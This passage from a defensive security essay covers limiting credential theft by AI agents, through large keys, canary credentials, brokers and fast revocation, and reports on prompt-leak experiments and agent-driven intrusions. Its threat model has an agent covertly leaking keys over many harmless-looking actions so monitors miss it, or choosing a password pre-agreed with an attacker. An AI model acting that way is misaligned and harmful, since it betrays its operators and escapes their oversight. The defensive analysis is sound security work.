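At one bit per second, leaking those 4 billion bits would take 127 years, compared with about two minutes for a 128-bit key.

The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can still read the big key when a message arrives, because that agent can derive the message's 128-bit key and leak it, or leak the message itself. The scheme stops the attacker from exfiltrating the ability to read all later messages.

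Ordinary web services do not use big keys, for practical reasons. Most expect the client to send the whole credential with every request, which is impractical for a gigabyte key. The services would instead have to send a challenge that selects positions in the key, and existing client software couldn't answer it. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway's scheme also needs the same key at both ends, so a service with a million customers would have to store a petabyte of keys. In the public-key versions from Alwen, Dodis and Wichs (2009), the service stores only a short public key for each customer, but both the client and the service still need new software.

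The network also has to be slow or closely limited. An agent free to upload files could send the whole gigabyte in 80 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so the operator still needs an upload limit like those proposed for model weights. A service willing to adopt challenges can get much of the benefit by keeping a 256-bit private key in a broker or security chip. Big keys make more sense where the software must read the key itself and has little outgoing bandwidth, such as on a machine that decrypts archives.

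### Fake credentials that report their own use

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a canary credential, so any use of one is a sign of theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with configuration files that seem to contain real cloud keys. When a thief tries one of the keys on Amazon's cloud, an alert goes out, and the decoy's records show which network address took it.

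An alert on use helps against covert leaks because it doesn't depend on how the string got out. Even if an agent spread a canary over 1,000 harmless-looking actions and no monitor noticed, the receiver would still set off the alert by logging in with it.

Alerts that scan the agent's output for the canary lack this advantage. Chauhan and Revankar tested such alerts on their 50 synthetic conversations with slow leaks, and the alerts caught three (6%). They did not test alerts that fire when the canary is used.

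They also give a formula for the value of planting several canaries. If an agent can see m real credentials and k canaries, and a thief who cannot tell them apart takes one at random, the chance of detection is

k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With one real key, nine canaries and a β of 1%, the chance is 89%.

With nine canaries, a thief who picks at random still gets the real key one time in ten. Even if the first use of a canary led to instant revocation, nine canaries would protect a fully leaked key only about as much as leaving 3.3 of its bits unknown (log₂ 10). The protection is even weaker if something in the context reveals which string a tool really uses.

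Canaries are far more useful alongside a broker. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the real credentials stay in the software that runs the tools, and the model sees only fakes. Then m is zero, every credential the agent can leak is a canary, and the formula gives 99%.

### The Dragos experiment

The security firm Dragos used canaries to find out what happens to prompts after they leave a customer's machine. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes how a team led by HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to AI providers between July and November 2026. Many of the prompts went through routers and marketplaces, which pass each request to one of several companies running the model.

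Each secret went to one provider in a single request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Any later use of a secret therefore showed that someone had read that prompt, and which route the prompt had taken.

Data from at least three hosting providers had been exposed. In the worst case, thieves stole a couple of hundred keys for Amazon's cloud, tested some within hours, and used them to make tens of thousands of calls. They looked for stored files and more secrets, and tried to add their own users to keep their access. Some of the stolen prompts had been rejected before any model ran, so Moore concluded that someone was copying the traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

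The agents did nothing wrong in these cases. A key in an agent's context travels to the model's host with every request, and anyone along the way can copy it in plain text. Limiting the agent's actions cannot prevent that, but a broker can by keeping the key out of the prompt.

Privacy settings were not a reliable substitute. Moore marked prompts to a Chinese AI laboratory's models for no data collection or retention, but found that the laboratory's systems opened secret links from about two-thirds of them.

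The experiment probably undercounts theft, since it would have missed a thief who copied a canary but never tried it. It also provides little evidence about customers who deal directly with a large provider, as Moore recommends for those who cannot run a model themselves. The router OpenRouter has since dropped three providers and is adopting the canary tests, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*.

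### How long an operator has to revoke a key

| Case | What the clock measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2026 | start of a search for secrets to first theft of data | 5 minutes |
| Entro's test | leak of a working key to first attempt to use it | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest |
| Dragos, some cloud keys | sending of the prompt to first test of the key | hours |
| Dragos, some web links | sending of the prompt to a visit | months |

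Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, written from GitGuardian's point of view, describes the fastest case, which comes from Microsoft's work on attackers who use AI agents. An agent searched public GitHub repositories, found an application's secret, and used it to log in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from a store of further secrets. When some requests failed because they used the wrong API version, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

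That article attributes the attack to ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out intrusions. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the attack only to agent software in general. The five minutes ran from the start of the search, and the secret may have been public for much longer.

Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* gives a better measure of the time from leak to abuse, because Entro, a security company, leaked the keys itself. The keys worked but had limited permissions. The test is undated, and the times apply to keys exposed where thieves already search. A covert leak goes to one receiver, who may act at once or wait.

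Given these times, a revocation request that waits for someone's approval will probably be too late once the whole key has arrived, so software has to revoke the key as soon as the alert fires. Even that may be too slow if the alert depends on cloud logs that take several minutes to arrive, which is a good reason to combine canaries with narrow permissions.

The canary's owner should revoke every real credential that was exposed in the same place, since the thief probably has those too. Giving each agent its own canary shows the owner which agent's credentials to revoke first. Revocation is also easier with a broker, because the broker can switch to a new key without changing the agent.

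Many organisations never revoke leaked keys at all. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Deleting a key from a file does not help, because the old version of the file usually survives. In another GitGuardian test, an agent examined a simulated repository with nine planted secrets and found eight in every run in which it investigated, including a key that had been removed in the change after it was added. Even slow revocation would stop thieves who find such keys months or years later.

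Like rotation, revocation does not remove what a thief has already set up. In one case, Microsoft saw attackers add a new login to an application and give it the highest administrative role, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*. The operator has to search the logs for keys, accounts and permissions added at any time while the credential was exposed.

Today's attack agents are fairly likely to trigger canaries. Agents recorded on Amazon's decoy servers routinely tested stolen keys to see whether they worked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that later ones may be quieter, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

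The issuer or the broker, not the agent, has to generate the replacement key, using a secure random generator. Irregular estimates that a password written by Claude Opus 4.6 has 27 bits of entropy. If an attacker gets 100 online guesses and the acceptable risk of a correct guess is one in a million, that would leave a leakage budget of only 0.4 bits. An agent working for an attacker could also choose a password they had agreed on in advance. The attacker would then know the password without receiving any bits, so limiting the agent's output wouldn't help.
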